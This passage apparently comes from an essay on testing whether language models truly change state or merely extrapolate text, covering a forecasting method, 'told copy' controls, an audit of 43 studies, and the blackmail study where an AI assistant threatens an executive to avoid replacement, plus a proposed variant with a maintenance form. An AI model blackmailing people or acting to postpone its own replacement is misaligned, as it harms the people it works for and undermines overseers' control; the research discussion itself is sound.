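If the forecasts are right about the direction and size of an effect, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change of state from a continuation of the text. The model could still have the state, since it would give the same answers either way. If the forecasts are wrong and the effect persists across repeated runs, it still needs an explanation, and the next step is to look for its cause inside the model.

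Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event, then fell part of the way back after a relaxation exercise. The forecasters that met the rule about developers were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and all three said they did not know the study. When asked how a person would score, all three correctly predicted the size of both the rise and the fall, but they did not get the score in every condition right.

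The forecasts missed two results. In the original study, GPT-4's anxiety score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which the researchers had used as a neutral text, but Schulz and Scheuber did not find this fall when they repeated the experiment on four newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the subject, the score repeatedly fell more after the relaxation exercise than any forecaster had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber do not take this as evidence that the model had been anxious, only as a starting point for investigation.

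This is one forecast of one study, and a model may have learned from a study even if its answers indicate otherwise. Forecasts can also fail for mundane reasons, such as the model's sensitivity to the wording of the request. But the method needs only a few hundred requests, and it would suit the blackmail study well. An experimenter could give both versions of the story to models from several developers and ask how often an AI assistant would resort to blackmail in each. At least one model should predate the study's publication in 2025. If the models predicted frequent blackmail with the threat and almost none without it, the published contrast would be what anyone who knew such stories would expect. I expect that result, though nobody appears to have checked.

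### Copies that only read about the training

A forecaster needs something to read. When training has put the behaviour into the weights, experimenters can instead use the told copy, as in the devaluation test, and give it either a description of the training or the training examples themselves. Suppose rewards have taught the robot's controller to find the dock by a detour. The told copy reads the record of those rewarded journeys and then faces the same blocked aisle. If it takes the detour too, the experiment has shown only behaviour that reading about the training can also produce.

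If it does not, the experimenter has to check that it could use the description. A small model may fail because it cannot understand a long record, so Schulz and Scheuber first want to see it use a similar description on a separate task. Even then, they consider the result weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because reading something and training on it can have different effects. Rewards may also have strengthened a character that the model already knew from its training text, such as a dutiful robot. To test this, the experimenter can tell another copy to play the character and see whether it behaves the same way.

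Almost no one has run these checks. Most of the 43 studies in Schulz and Scheuber's audit had an identical copy for comparison, but no study of a machine trained on text ruled out extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. On this point, 27 studies remained untested, including ten of the 11 from AI safety. One of the untested studies was Schulz's own experiment on rewards and control, which had no told copy.

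Extrapolation was not a possible explanation in nine other studies, either because the agents had never learned from text or because the researchers had altered the network and kept the input the same in every condition. The remaining seven had not tried to change the machine's state. In 13 of the 43, the study's own data favoured a rival explanation, usually because a description or an instruction reproduced at least part of the effect. The audit covers psychiatric states and similar changes rather than goals. "Untested" describes a study's design, not its subject, so a comparison with a told copy could still vindicate any of the 27.

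### Whether a learned script can be a goal

Someone deciding whether to let a model handle the company's email may not care where its behaviour came from. Blackmail harms an executive just as much if the model is copying the plot of a thriller. Learning a behaviour from stories also doesn't rule out having a goal, since people learn many of their ambitions that way. Whether behaviour is goal-directed depends on how it responds to changes in its outcome, regardless of its origin.

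This is a good argument against dismissing a result merely because a forecast predicted it. It does not show that the model has the goal, because a script and a goal lead to different predictions when the action that fits the story is not the one that achieves the goal. In a modified version of the blackmail scenario, the model could postpone its replacement by a year by filing a routine maintenance form. The emails would still reveal the executive's affair, but he would no longer have any say in the decision. A model that is trying to stay in operation should file the form and leave him alone, while a model that is continuing a thriller would be more likely to bring up the affair than to file the form.

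The experimenter would then change the form so that in half the copies it only updates a phone number. If the model files the form only when doing so postpones the replacement, its behaviour depends on the outcome, and someone predicting that behaviour has little need to know that the model learned to value staying in operation from novels. If it threatens the executive in both versions, the script is a better guide to what it will do next than a goal of staying in operation. It then matters what triggers the script, because one that starts only when a scenario looks like a famous test may never run in a real office, while one that starts whenever an assistant finds a secret and a deadline could run in many.
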